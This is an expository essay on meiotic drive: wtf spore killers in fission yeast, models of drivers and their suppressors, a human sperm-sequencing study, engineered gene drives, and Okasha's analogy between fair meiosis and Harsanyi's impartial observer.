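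A *wtf* poison attacks any spore without a matching antidote, so a rival chromosome usually becomes resistant by acquiring one. It has no target to lose, whereas a fruit fly chromosome can escape its killer by losing Responder.

Recombination can still alter a killer if the rival chromosome has a different *wtf* gene and the crossover falls inside the gene. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, made four hybrid genes of this kind from a driver, *wtf23*, and an antidote-only gene, *wtf18*. They tested the proteins in baker's yeast, where a working poison stops growth. All four hybrids made a working poison. Two made an antidote that failed against it, so a spore would gain no protection from inheriting the gene. Another, *wtfC4*, made a poison that its own antidote could stop but neither parent gene's antidote could.

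Wang and colleagues propose that recombination creates new drivers in this way. A duplicate of a common driver cannot spread by killing, because nearly every spore already has the antidote to its poison, but a hybrid with a new poison could. When they built *wtfC4* into fission yeast, however, they saw no drive. They suggest that the cells may not have processed its RNA correctly, or that the genetic background interfered, so it is still unclear whether recombination produces working drivers in nature.

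### A larger share of fewer spores

If every spore without the driver D dies, a heterozygous cell leaves two surviving spores instead of four. D's share of the survivors rises from half to 100%, but the number of copies of D is still two.

Now suppose that D has frequency p in a randomly mating population, the rival allele d has frequency q, and homozygotes lose no spores. The general equation for drive then reduces to

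p′ = p / (1 − pq).

The numerator is p because D leaves as many copies as it would under fair meiosis. The denominator is the fraction of spores that survive. When D and d are equally common, a quarter of all spores die and D rises from 50% to 67% in one generation. D hardly gains while it is rare, because pq is then close to zero.

Any harm beyond the killing can therefore stop a rare driver. If D reduces the output of every cell that carries it by a fraction c, its frequency after one generation is

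p′ = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + q²).

This is larger than p only when p is greater than c. A driver that lowers fitness by 2% declines from a frequency of 1% but spreads from 3%. The reduction could come from the gene itself or from a harmful allele close to it. Wang and colleagues individually deleted each of the 25 *wtf* genes in the laboratory strain and found no effect on growth. Their tests covered only asexual growth and would have missed small differences, and even a small reduction in fitness can stop a rare driver from spreading.

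A new driver starts as a single copy, so its early survival depends mostly on chance. *Diverse mating phenotypes* simulated populations of 10 to 100,000 individuals, with one copy of a harmless driver in each population at the start. The driver persisted more often in the smaller populations, where a single copy is a larger share of the total.

Killing could give the gene a larger advantage if the surviving spores benefited from the deaths, for example by taking up nutrients meant for the others. In the team's laboratory populations, the model best matched the spread of *wtf4* when it included no such benefit.

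### Antidotes without a poison

Hu and colleagues counted 25 *wtf* genes in the laboratory strain and 32 in the strain from Spain. Wang and colleagues found between 24 and 37 in each of 21 strains, including those disabled by mutations. According to *Diverse mating phenotypes*, strains have 4 to 14 drivers and 8 to 17 genes that make only an antidote. Bravo Núñez, Sabbarini and colleagues tested 22 more *wtf* genes and found eight new drivers, some sharing as little as 30% of their amino acids with known ones (*Dramatically diverse Schizosaccharomyces pombe wtf meiotic drivers all display high gamete-killing efficiency*, 2020).

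*A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes how an antidote-only gene suppresses a driver if its protein is similar enough to the driver's own antidote. The suppressor can be anywhere in the genome. Hu and colleagues put a killer gene on chromosome 2 and a non-killing version of it on chromosome 1, and spores that inherited only the non-killing version survived.

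Such a suppressor gains directly because it protects only the spores that inherit it. Suppose a cell has one copy of a driver and, on another chromosome, one copy of a matching antidote-only gene. A quarter of the spores inherit both, a quarter only the driver, a quarter only the suppressor and a quarter neither. Only the last group dies, so three quarters of the spores survive instead of half. The driver is then in two thirds of the survivors instead of all of them. The suppressor is also in two thirds, instead of the half it would be in without this advantage.

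Nuckolls and colleagues propose that antidote-only genes are former drivers that lost the ability to make a poison. Natural selection preserves them while the matching driver is present, and they decay once it is gone. The suppressor *Nmy* in *Drosophila simulans* also descends from the driver it silences.

The sequence of *wtf4* differs between the laboratory strain and *kambucha* more than 20 times as much as the rest of the genome does on average. Nuckolls and colleagues see this as a sign of an arms race with suppressors, but there may be another reason. Edvalson and Larracuente describe a 2024 model of populations with several related *wtf* drivers, in which natural selection can favour a driver that diverges from the others even without suppressors, because a new poison can kill spores that the other drivers' antidotes would otherwise have protected.

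### Mating within a clone

Killing happens only in heterozygotes, so a driver depends on matings between different strains. Most wild strains of fission yeast can switch mating type as they grow, which allows a cell to mate with close relatives. Biologists measure this inbreeding with a coefficient, F, which is 0 when mating is random and 1 when every mating is between cells of the same kind.

The fraction of heterozygotes is 2pq(1 − F), and the equation for a harmless driver becomes

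p′ = p / (1 − (1 − F)pq).

Inbreeding reduces the number of deaths and slows the driver's spread. With F = 0.5 and both alleles equally common, an eighth of spores die instead of a quarter, and D rises from 50% to 57% instead of 67%. If the driver also reduces fitness by c, the threshold frequency rises from c to c/(1 − F), so it doubles when F is 0.5. Inbreeding can therefore eliminate a driver that reduces fitness in this way and would have spread under random mating, but it only delays a driver without this effect unless F is 1.

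*Diverse mating phenotypes* measured F by mixing cells with two fluorescent colours and counting how often cells of different colours mated. F averaged 0.57 in the laboratory strain, while *kambucha* and several other strains mated more randomly. Cells also inbred more when they were sparse. In laboratory populations that started with equal numbers of cells with and without *wtf4*, the driver spread at about the rate the model predicts for F = 0.5. It spread faster in strains that could not switch mating type. The model fitted the random-mating populations less well in later generations, perhaps because cells were losing their fluorescent markers.

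Nobody knows how often the yeast mates outside its clone in the wild. Genetic comparisons suggest only 20 to 60 such episodes since two ancestral lineages began to mix. This is probably an underestimate, because drive and reduced recombination hide some of the evidence.

When different strains do mate, most of their spores can die. If a hybrid is heterozygous for n unlinked killers, a spore needs all n antidotes to survive, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With four killers, about 6% of spores live. Hu and colleagues note that often fewer than 5% of spores survive in crosses between wild strains. Killers cannot explain all of these deaths, because the strains also have rearranged chromosomes and because most *wtf* genes are on chromosome 3, so they are not all inherited independently.

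A spore can also survive by inheriting both copies of chromosome 3, which carry the antidotes from both parents. *Atypical meiosis can be adaptive in outcrossed Schizosaccharomyces pombe* argues that mutations that make meiosis less accurate can therefore be an advantage in crosses between strains, even though they are harmful in inbred yeast.

### Older than the species

*The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* (De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports *wtf* genes in three fission yeasts besides *S. pombe*. In 2017 Hu and colleagues had believed that only *S. pombe* had them. The ancestors of the three other species separated from those of *S. pombe* more than 100 million years ago. Including disabled copies, *S. octosporus* has 83 *wtf* genes, *S. osmophilus* at least 42 and *S. cryophilus* 5.

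The positions of the *wtf* genes suggest that the species inherited them from a common ancestor, rather than that the genes moved between species more recently. In three of the four species, at least one *wtf* gene lies between the same two neighbouring genes, and the neighbours' family trees match the species tree. De Carvalho and colleagues also showed that some of the *S. octosporus* genes drive. They infer that the common ancestor already had *wtf* drivers, though nobody can test the ancestral genes directly.

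The family's age is surprising because a driver stops gaining an advantage once it reaches fixation or meets a complete suppressor, and mutations should then disable it. De Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the *wtf* family has outlasted its individual members because its genes keep duplicating and exchanging sequence, which produces new drivers. A second family of single-gene killers, *tdk*, may have lasted in the same way. In the preprint *Evolutionary persistence and divergence of the tdk killer meiotic driver family*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that it has active members in both *S. pombe* and *S. cryophilus*. The *tdk* drivers kill after the spores germinate, and the three the team compared do not protect against one another.

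## When the rest of the genome restores fair transmission

Fruit flies have many suppressors of SD, while wild mice seem to have almost no suppressors of the t haplotype. Leigh explained why suppressors should evolve. Only alleles close to a driver on the same chromosome share its gain. If the driver harms its carriers, its spread harms alleles everywhere else in the genome, so natural selection favours any of them that suppress it. Leigh used "cabal" for the few loci that gain and "commonwealth" for the rest. Scott and West trace the phrase "parliament of genes" to Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

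Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, argues that selection within a single population can remove a harmful driver by favouring "honest meioses" that resist distortion. If so, removing the driver doesn't depend on competition between populations, in which those that have it die out.

Each suppressor spreads or disappears according to its effect on its own transmission. The political language can mislead here, because genes don't vote or form coalitions. The size of the majority matters because a suppressor first has to arise by mutation, and more genes mean more places where that can happen.

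### Near the driver and far from it

A modifier is an allele that changes the strength of drive at another locus. Veller reports Ilan Eshel's general result, published in 1985, that selection always favours unlinked modifiers that bring transmission closer to fairness, while a linked modifier can gain by making drive stronger. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, found that suppressors of a driver that kills homozygotes always increase, even if they work only partly, while enhancers increase only if they are linked tightly enough to the driver. In *Why Is Mendelian Segregation So Exact?* (1991), James Crow attributed exact segregation to unlinked suppressors.

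A numerical example shows where the difference comes from. In the model where only DD individuals are harmed, with a strength of drive δ = 0.05 and a loss s = 0.1, D settles at a frequency of δ/s = 1/2, and the mean output is 0.975 of what it was without the driver. On the doubled scale used earlier for Okasha's figures, a copy of D returns 1.05 in a Dd individual and 0.90 in a DD individual, while a copy of d returns 0.95 in a Dd individual and 1.00 in a dd individual. Copies of both alleles therefore return 0.975 on average.

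If an enhancer arises right beside D and doubles δ to 0.10, the return on that chromosome in Dd individuals rises to 1.10. Its average return then rises to 1.00, about 2.6% above the mean. If a suppressor arises right beside d instead, the return on that chromosome in Dd individuals rises from 0.95 to 1.00, and its average return is also 1.00. Selection on the driver's own chromosome can therefore favour stronger drive as much as fair transmission.

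A modifier on another chromosome enters half of a heterozygote's gametes regardless of how it affects D. Its effect on D changes only how often the two end up in the same gamete. A suppressor shares 50% of its gametes with D instead of 52.5%, so fewer of the offspring that inherit it are DD. Selection acts against an enhancer because it shares more of its gametes with D, and more of the offspring that inherit it are therefore DD.

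Eshel's result assumes that drive works the same way in both sexes, and it can fail otherwise. If heterozygotes (Aa) are fitter than either homozygote, and A gets into every sperm and a into every egg, then all offspring are Aa, the fittest type. An unlinked suppressor that restored fair transmission in either sex would produce some homozygotes, so selection would remove it. No natural driver described so far works like this, but the example shows that fair transmission isn't always best for the rest of the genome.

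### Recombination as a defence

A population can also evolve defences that work against many drivers at once. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, propose that new drive systems continually arise and that selection favours genes that increase crossing over, because crossing over breaks up these systems and reduces the harm they do. They offered this as a new explanation for recombination. Veller adds that inbreeding and the mechanics of meiosis could also evolve in response to repeated drive.

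Presgraves and colleagues point out that long-lived drivers with several parts have acquired inversions in maize, flies, mice and the fungus *Neurospora*, as expected if recombination threatens such drivers.

Crossing over would also defeat a simpler cheat, a gene that kills the sister of the cell it is in during meiosis. Suppose that D kills the sister cell after the first division. If no crossover has occurred between D and the centromere, one cell has both copies of D and the other has both copies of d, so only d is lost. After a crossover there, each cell has one D and one d, so killing either cell destroys a copy of D. If D instead acts after the second division, it kills another D when there was no crossover, because the sister cells carry the same allele, and it kills d when there was one. A gene that cannot adjust to where the crossovers fell will therefore sometimes kill its own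 copies, whichever division it acts after. With the thorough shuffling assumed earlier for maize, it would do so in two thirds of meioses if it acts after the first division and in one third if it acts after the second.

Recombination does not stop every driver. The *wtf* poisons of fission yeast reach all the spores, so it does not matter which ones are sisters. Ab10 in maize even needs crossovers to reach the egg.

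### Strong distorters disappear and weak ones stay

A suppressor can itself reduce fitness, so selection favours it only if the driver is harmful enough. Scott and West modelled this for "trait distorters", genes that increase their own transmission by changing some trait of the organism. Their distorter reduces its carrier's output by a fraction c and spreads to fixation when c < δ(1 − c), the condition given earlier.

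Suppose an unlinked suppressor now arises, and individuals with both it and the distorter produce 1 − u. Since everyone has the distorter, individuals without the suppressor produce 1 − c, so the suppressor spreads if u < c. The strength of drive doesn't matter, because no heterozygotes remain for the distorter to drive in.

Once the suppressor is common, the distorter disappears because it has lost its transmission advantage while its carriers still suffer the fitness loss u. If the suppressor is active even when the distorter is absent, the suppressor instead goes to fixation, and the distorter can survive without biasing transmission.

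In one simulation, Scott and West let the size of the distortion, z, vary from 0 to 1, with δ = z, c = z/2 and u = 0.1. A distorter with z below 0.2 does less harm than its suppressor would, so the suppressor doesn't spread. A stronger distorter causes the suppressor to spread, and then disappears. But weak distorters tend to become stronger, because a slightly stronger version replaces a weaker one if the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. With these figures it does all the way up to z = 1, so the distorter evolves past 0.2 and is suppressed. In simulated populations of 2,000 individuals, where both loci could mutate freely, average distortion and suppression rose together at first, and then the distorters vanished.

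Scott and West also found that stronger distorters usually disappear faster, because selection favors their suppressors more strongly. They argue that silencing one gene by RNA interference reduces an organism's fitness very little, so the distortions that remain should be small.

### How long the genome waits for a suppressor

These results assume that a suitable suppressor soon arises. Scott and West relaxed this assumption in a model of the whole genome. Let θ be the share of loci in the cabal, which can produce distorters of a given trait, and let 1 − θ be the share that can produce suppressors. If the genome has G loci, and each produces distorters or suppressors at the rates m and n per generation, a new distorter arises every 1/(θGm) generations and its suppressor follows 1/((1 − θ)Gn) generations later. If each spreads quickly once it has arisen, the fraction of time during which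 a distorter is active is

θm / ((1 − θ)n).

The average distortion is z times this fraction. If the rates are equal, a cabal of 10% of the genome distorts the trait a ninth of the time, and a cabal of 1% about a hundredth of the time. The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces both distorters and suppressors faster.

How much of the time a trait is distorted also depends on the ratio of the rates at which distorters and suppressors arise. If suppressors are ten times harder to produce than distorters, a cabal of 1% distorts the trait about a tenth of the time. This ratio is hard to estimate, and the long absence of suppressors of SR and the t haplotype suggests that it may differ greatly between drivers.

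Scott and West also simulated several distorters at once, over 30,000 generations. When the cabal made up 10% of the genome, distortion was low and genome size made little difference. When it made up 50%, distortion increased with genome size if each distorter needed its own suppressor, and decreased if any suppressor could partly suppress any distorter. They note that real cabals are usually a small part of the genome.

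They explicitly exclude sperm killers such as SD. An X chromosome that produces extra daughters gains from the same change in sex ratio that puts other genes at a disadvantage. SD gains by disabling rival sperm, and any further harm to the fly does not help SD get transmitted. Selection on SD itself would therefore reduce that harm, as would selection on the rest of the genome. The prediction that cheats evolve to do more harm, and so bring about their own suppression, does not apply to sperm killers.

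There is some good evidence that suppression evolves against sex-ratio drivers. Scott and West cite surveys of *D. simulans* in which populations with stronger distortion also had more suppression, and experiments in which populations of two fly species evolved suppression after receiving a driving X. Suppressors of another kind of sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in as few as about five generations. But a skewed sex ratio gives every autosomal locus an unusually strong advantage from suppression, so we can't infer from these cases how well the argument works for drivers that don't affect the sex ratio.

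### The driver's chromosome or another one?

Selection for a suppressor is strongest right beside the driver, but most loci are on other chromosomes. Veller asked which of these matters more. In his model, a single copy of a costless suppressor, M, arises somewhere in the genome after D has settled at the frequency δ/s.

If M arises beside D, it is stuck with a harmful allele that no longer drives, and it almost certainly disappears. If it arises beside d, its advantage is about p²s, which is the 2.6% of the earlier example in slightly rounded form. A new allele with a small advantage has a chance of surviving its first, risky generations equal to about twice that advantage. Since M arises beside d with probability 1 − p, the average chance for a tightly linked suppressor is

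2p²(1 − p)s.

For an unlinked suppressor, the advantage is the product of three numbers. A share 2p(1 − p) of individuals are heterozygotes, in which M has an effect. There, M reduces the share of its gametes that contain D by δ/2. Offspring that inherit D lose ps on average, because they are DD with probability p. The product is p²(1 − p)δs. Half of the association between M and d also survives into each following generation, which doubles the total advantage. Doubling again to get the chance of survival gives

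4p²(1 − p)δs.

An unlinked suppressor is 2δ times as likely to become established as a tightly linked one. With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, about 1 in 40 tightly linked suppressors becomes established, compared with about 1 in 400 unlinked ones.

Veller found it surprising that the harm, s, cancels out and that strong drive favours unlinked suppressors, even though a linked suppressor avoids losing to the driver. A suppressor beside d gains by staying with the healthier allele, however strong the drive was. An unlinked suppressor can separate itself from D only by undoing drive, and it does so more effectively when there is more drive to undo.

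Suppose now that the genome has N chromosomes of equal length, that there is no crossing over, and that suppressors are equally likely to arise anywhere. Each of the N − 1 other chromosomes produces successful suppressors at 2δ times the rate of the driver's own. Together they produce more if 2δ(N − 1) > 1, which means

N > 1 + 1/(2δ).

The threshold is 11 chromosomes when δ = 0.05 and 2 when δ = 1/2, the highest possible average across the sexes for a driver that works in only one. With 23 chromosomes, as in humans, unlinked suppressors should predominate if a driver gets into more than about 51.1% of gametes. Crossing over lowers the threshold because loci far from the driver on the same chromosome then lose much of their advantage.

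This can change if a suppressor even slightly reduces its carrier's fitness. In the example, an unlinked suppressor has an advantage of only 0.125% per generation, so a fitness reduction of 0.2% stops it from spreading. A suppressor beside d would keep almost all of its 2.6% advantage. Veller concludes that suppression of weak drive may often come from the driver's own chromosome, especially if suppression reduces fitness, but that when drive is strong and suppression does not reduce fitness, a genome needs only a few chromosomes for unlinked suppressors to predominate.

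Whether a suppressor is linked to the driver also depends on how it works. Mutations that remove a driver's target, such as the loss of Responder, occur on the rival chromosome, so they count as linked. Centromere proteins are usually encoded on a different chromosome from the driving centromere. Suppressors of a driving X have to come from other chromosomes, because a suppressor on the X would lose the advantage it gets from drive.

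SD roughly fits the prediction for strong drive, since most of the Raleigh strains had suppressors on other chromosomes. The fit is only rough because the model assumes that a single copy of the driver does no harm.

### What checks each driver

The table compares the five kinds of natural driver. The harm listed is in addition to the loss each driver causes its rival allele.

| Driver | How it cheats | Who else pays | What checks it | Outcome |
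|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD in fruit flies | Disables sperm with many Responder repeats | Carrier males, and flies with two copies | Suppressors on several chromosomes, and harm to carriers | Usually 1 to 5% of chromosomes |
| t haplotype in mice | Makes rival sperm swim badly | Embryos with two copies, and carrier males facing competition | Death of homozygotes and sperm competition | Often 6 to 25% of mice carry it |
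| Driving X in flies | Disables sperm with a Y | The autosomes, through a surplus of daughters | Suppressors in *D. simulans*, harm to females with two copies in *D. pseudoobscura* | Mostly silent in *D. simulans*, up to 30% of X chromosomes in *D. pseudoobscura* |
| Centromeres and knobs in female meiosis | Move towards the egg | Plants with two copies | Mainly harm to homozygotes | About 6% of maize lines, 35 to 45% of chromosomes in one monkeyflower population |
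| *wtf* genes in fission yeast | Poison spores that lack the antidote | Unlinked genes in the dead spores | Matching antidotes, and mating within a clone | Several active drivers in each strain |

Only SD and the drivers of *D. simulans* closely match Leigh's account, in which unlinked genes do most of the suppressing. Where harm to homozygotes is the main check on a driver, the driver persists and continues to harm the population. The antidote-only genes of yeast can be unlinked to the driver, but they save only the spores that inherit them, which gives these genes a direct advantage that an unlinked suppressor in an animal usually lacks.

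Selection for a driver's suppressors is also weaker when the driver is rare. The formula for an unlinked suppressor's advantage, 2p²(1 − p)δs, can be applied roughly to the t haplotype, with s = 1 and an average δ of 0.4. If two thirds of mice carried t, as predicted without sperm competition, the advantage would be about 6% per generation. If 12% carry it, the advantage is about 0.3%, and a suppressor that slightly reduced fitness in other ways would fail. This calculation leaves out any gain from restoring the sperm of carrier males, so it only partly explains why suppressors are missing. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve so readily against some drivers and not others.

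Known drivers are not a representative sample, so to judge how well fair transmission holds in general, we need to look at loci that nobody chose for being unfair.

### Sperm from 25 men

Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, looked for drive in DNA sequences from 41,189 human sperm. The sperm came from 25 donors, with 969 to 3,377 from each. Earlier studies of single sperm had used fewer than 500 per donor and tested only selected loci.

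The sequencing read only about 1% of each sperm's DNA. This was enough because all of a man's sperm are mixtures of the same two sets of chromosomes. The team's program groups the fragments to reconstruct the donor's two versions of each chromosome, then works out which version each sperm carries at each point along the chromosome. In simulated data of similar quality, it filled in the missing sequence with over 99.9% accuracy.

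For each donor, the team tested whether either version of any stretch of the 22 autosomes appeared in significantly more than half of the sperm. None did, after they allowed for the number of tests. The largest deviation was at the end of chromosome 2 in one donor, where 56.2% of 1,571 sperm had the same version. (The paper gives the count as 833, which would be 53%. A count of 883 would fit both the percentage and the reported p-value.)

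The study could detect moderate drive but not weak drive. With 1,711 sperm, the average per donor, it had a 68% chance of detecting an allele that got into 57% of sperm and a 91% chance of detecting one that got into 58%. With 950 sperm, it had an 84% chance of detecting one that got into 60%. A driver that killed nearly all rival sperm would have been obvious. Its own locus would seem to have only one allele, but neighbouring stretches of chromosome would reveal the bias, as they did in all 2,200 of the team's simulations.

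Carioscia and colleagues also looked for many small biases across the genome. Two sperm from the same man match at a heterozygous locus with probability k² + (1 − k)², which equals 1/2 + δ²/2. The average match rate across all pairs was 49.9996%, as expected under fair meiosis. An earlier family study found that siblings shared 50.43% of alleles, but it counted surviving children, so deaths before birth could have contributed. Neither measure is sensitive to weak drive, because δ is squared. If every locus had a k of 51%, the match rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

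These results are good evidence that strong sperm killing on the autosomes is uncommon in men, but weaker evidence against rare drivers. If a driver were on 1 to 5% of chromosomes, as SD is, a sample of 25 unrelated men would have about a 40 to 90% chance of including at least one heterozygote. The study also could not detect drive in female meiosis, where centromeres compete, and it left out the sex chromosomes, where biologists have found most of the drivers in flies.

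Carioscia and colleagues sampled sperm regardless of how well the sperm could swim or fertilise, so they would have missed even a human equivalent of the t haplotype, which gains its advantage on the way to the egg.

### Drivers that leave no unequal ratio

Fair ratios might also hide drivers that have become evenly matched. Veller quotes Graham Bell's 1982 suggestion that alleles distorting transmission nearly always spread, so that most genomes are full of them. Mendelian ratios would then appear because the two chromosomes of a pair are "very nearly balanced" for drivers, although either chromosome would win easily against the original, driverless one.

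Counting sperm within a population can't rule this out, because if both chromosomes have the same driver, there is no heterozygote to test. Crosses are more informative. Fission yeast, which has healthy strains but nearly sterile hybrids, looks much like Bell's picture. *D. simulans* and its relatives also have hidden drivers, although suppressors have usually silenced them. These examples show that Bell's explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for fair transmission at most loci. Nobody has found that removing hidden drivers generally makes inheritance unfair.

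Presgraves and colleagues argue that past drive has left traces in DNA. Genes involved in meiosis and sperm development often evolve quickly, though one would expect natural selection to preserve genes with such basic functions. Flies and mammals also have gene families that have multiplied on both the X and Y chromosomes and are active in the testis. This pattern would arise if a driver on the X gained copies and a suppressor on the Y then did the same.

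One such pattern involves *Stellate*, a gene with many copies on the X of *D. melanogaster*. Small RNAs from a related set of genes on the Y keep it silent. Males with both sets or neither are fertile, but males with only *Stellate* are sterile. The fly therefore needs neither set except to deal with the other. Laurence Hurst proposed that *Stellate* was the remnant of an old driver, and later experiments confirmed that it can skew the sex ratio.

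Most traces are less conclusive. As Presgraves and colleagues acknowledge, an allele that spread by drive leaves the same marks in neighbouring DNA as one that spread because it helped the organism. Direct tests are often inconclusive too. A harmless driver that got into 51% of heterozygotes' gametes in both sexes would rise from 1% to 99% frequency in about 460 generations, which is fast by evolutionary standards. But an ordinary breeding experiment would need nearly 20,000 of the heterozygotes' offspring to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

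### Engineered drivers

Biologists are also building drivers to spread chosen genes through wild populations, such as mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Presgraves and colleagues say each construct needs a drive and a payload that produces the desired effect. The payload might reduce the number of mosquitoes or prevent them from hosting the parasite.

Many designs cut a particular sequence on the rival chromosome, and the cell then repairs the cut by copying in the driver. A mutation in that sequence can prevent the cut, and Veller notes that resistance to such a driver is especially likely to arise this way. The mutation is at the drive locus, so it is as tightly linked as a suppressor can be, and it plays the same role as the loss of Responder repeats in flies. If the organism needs the target sequence, however, many mutations that block the cut will also harm their carriers, which makes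 resistance less likely to spread.

Suppressors could also arise on other chromosomes if the driver reduces fitness. Presgraves and colleagues expect some to use RNA interference, which could silence either the drive or the payload. If only the payload is silenced, the construct may keep spreading without having its intended effect. By Leigh's argument, selection for such suppressors should be strongest when a driver is designed to shrink a population, because the rest of the genome would gain by preventing the harm the driver is meant to cause. Unlinked genes would gain much less from silencing a payload that blocked the malaria parasite without reducing the mosquito's fitness.

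## Fair meiosis as a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls used the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to ask what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Someone who might turn out to be rich or poor, healthy or ill, has no reason to favour one group over another. Binmore (2007) writes that, to people in this position, the advantages of life in that society would seem to be distributed "as though by a lottery".

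Fair meiosis involves an actual lottery. Several biologists have noticed its resemblance to the veil of ignorance, but Okasha was the first to make the resemblance mathematically exact. He relied less on Rawls than on the economist John Harsanyi, who had published a similar thought experiment in the 1950s.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, imagined an impartial observer comparing societies in which he would have an equal chance of being any member. When the observer imagines being a particular person, he adopts that person's preferences. His utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that he prefers the option with the highest expected value. In a society of n people, his chance of being each person is 1/n, so his expected utility is the average of the members' utilities. Harsanyi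 concluded that a just society maximises average utility. Rawls rejected this treatment of uncertainty and argued for maximin, the rule of choosing the society whose worst-off member does best.

Suppose there are two people and two possible societies, X and Y. The first person's utility is 16 in X and 9 in Y, and the second person's is 0 in X and 4 in Y. Harsanyi's observer chooses X because its average utility is 8, compared with 6.5 in Y. Under maximin, Y is better because its worst-off member has 4, compared with 0 in X.

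The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that these averages measure anything morally important. Harsanyi took his concept of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, some scale of utilities represents them. But the scale is partly arbitrary. If we multiply all the second person's utilities by ten, they represent her preferences equally well, but the average in Y rises to 24.5 and is now higher than the average in X. Harsanyi took the relative scales from the observer's own preferences between being one person and being another, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't determine what those preferences should be.

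The other difficulty remains even if people's utilities are comparable. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of her utility on Harsanyi's scale. Taking square roots keeps her options in the same order, so her preferences don't rule this out. Average well-being is then 2 in X and 2.5 in Y, yet Harsanyi's observer still chooses X. To conclude that society should maximise average well-being, Harsanyi needs a measure of well-being that is comparable between people and linear in probability, meaning that a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their chances.

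Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, showed that the argument works if well-being has these properties, but he thought the assumption that well-being is linear in probability was hard to justify. Economists and philosophers still disagree about how serious this objection is. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise numerical meaning independent of his kind of utility.

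### Two alleles as a society

Okasha applies Harsanyi's argument to a heterozygote with alleles A and a. The alleles are the members of society, and the alternatives are the organism's possible gametic outputs. Each output specifies how many successful gametes the organism leaves and which allele each one carries. If it leaves two, the possible outputs are AA, Aa, aA and aa, where the first letter is the allele in the first gamete it makes and the second letter is the allele in the second.

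Okasha says that an allele "prefers" the output in which it leaves more copies, meaning that natural selection would favour producing that output. Allele A prefers Aa to aaa because it leaves one copy instead of none. The organism ranks outputs only by their total number of gametes, so it prefers aaa, which has three, to Aa, which has two.

This conflict disappears if the only choice is between fair lotteries. With two gametes and fair meiosis, each of the four outputs has a probability of 1/4. The expected number of copies of A is

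¼·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·1 + ¼·0 = 1,

and the same is true of a. With N gametes, each allele expects N/2 copies, so A, a and the organism all rank fair lotteries in the same order.

This argument does not yet include an impartial observer. Okasha's Proposition 1 connects the two by showing that two ways of ranking the outputs give identical results. An output has N gametes, n of which carry A.

1. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being A, which leaves n copies, or a, which leaves N − n. He values the output at ½n + ½(N − n) = N/2.
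2. An allele behind the "meiotic veil" cannot distinguish this output from any other with N gametes, so it has to value the fair lottery over all of them. Each gamete carries that allele with probability 1/2, so the lottery is worth N/2.

The two values are equal for every output, so they give the same ranking, by total number of gametes. Rawls's maximin rule would rank outputs differently. It would favour a single pair of gametes, one with each allele, over ten gametes that all carry allele a, because the worse-off allele would leave one copy instead of none.

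The proof is short because both methods divide the total number of gametes by two. Okasha cites the philosopher Philippe Mongin's remark that Weymark's version of Harsanyi's theorem is more a routine application of decision theory than a theorem, and the same could be said of Proposition 1. Proposition 1's importance depends on whether its assumptions about value are true of genes.

### Why counting copies is enough

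Sen and Weymark's objection does not apply here because fitness replaces utility. Okasha defines fitness as a number of copies, which is the same unit for every allele, so nobody has to decide how much one copy of A is worth compared with one copy of a.

Fitness is also linear in probability if the population is very large and the risks are independent across organisms. Suppose that organisms of one type leave either one or three offspring with equal probability, while a rival type always leaves 1.9 on average. If each organism's outcome is independent, about half of the first type leave one offspring and half leave three. They average about 2 in every generation, so they outcompete the rival.

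Now suppose the weather affects them all alike, so that each leaves three offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. Their expected number is still 2, but over one good year and one bad year their numbers grow by a factor of 3 × 1 = 3, while the rival's grow by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. The rival wins in the long run despite its lower expected number, so expected number is the wrong measure when everyone shares the same luck.

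Okasha argues that meiosis satisfies the independence condition, because knowing which allele one heterozygote passes on doesn't help us predict which allele another passes on. This applies only to uncertainty about which allele gets into each gamete; the total number of gametes may still depend on the weather.

Counting copies for only one generation can also mislead. Okasha's measure gives ten daughters the same value as five daughters and five sons, so it leaves out Fisher's reason why natural selection favours suppressors of a driving X. Appealing to fitness meets Sen and Weymark's objection only if each successful gamete has the same prospects.

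### One coin or many?

Proposition 1 holds for more than fair meiosis. Okasha calls a lottery symmetric if swapping the two alleles leaves it unchanged, and any symmetric lottery gives each allele an expected N/2 copies. Fair meiosis is the symmetric lottery that tosses a separate coin for each gamete. An organism could instead toss one coin for all its gametes, so that every gamete carries A or every gamete carries a. With two gametes, the outputs AA and aa would each have a probability of 1/2, and the expected number of copies of each allele would still be one. This would align the alleles' interests just as well, so the alignment of interests doesn't explain why meiosis uses separate coins.

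Okasha says he does not know, but suggests that separate tosses may be simpler to carry out, or that independence between gametes may have its own advantage.

The independence condition requires organisms to be independent of each other, not the gametes of one organism, so it does not answer the question. If each heterozygote tossed a single coin for all its gametes, about half of the heterozygotes in a large population would pass on only A and the other half only a, and expected number would still be the right measure. The condition would fail if one toss determined the result for every heterozygote in the population. If A and a were equally common, A's frequency would then go from 50% to either 75% or 25% in one generation, whatever its effect on the organism.

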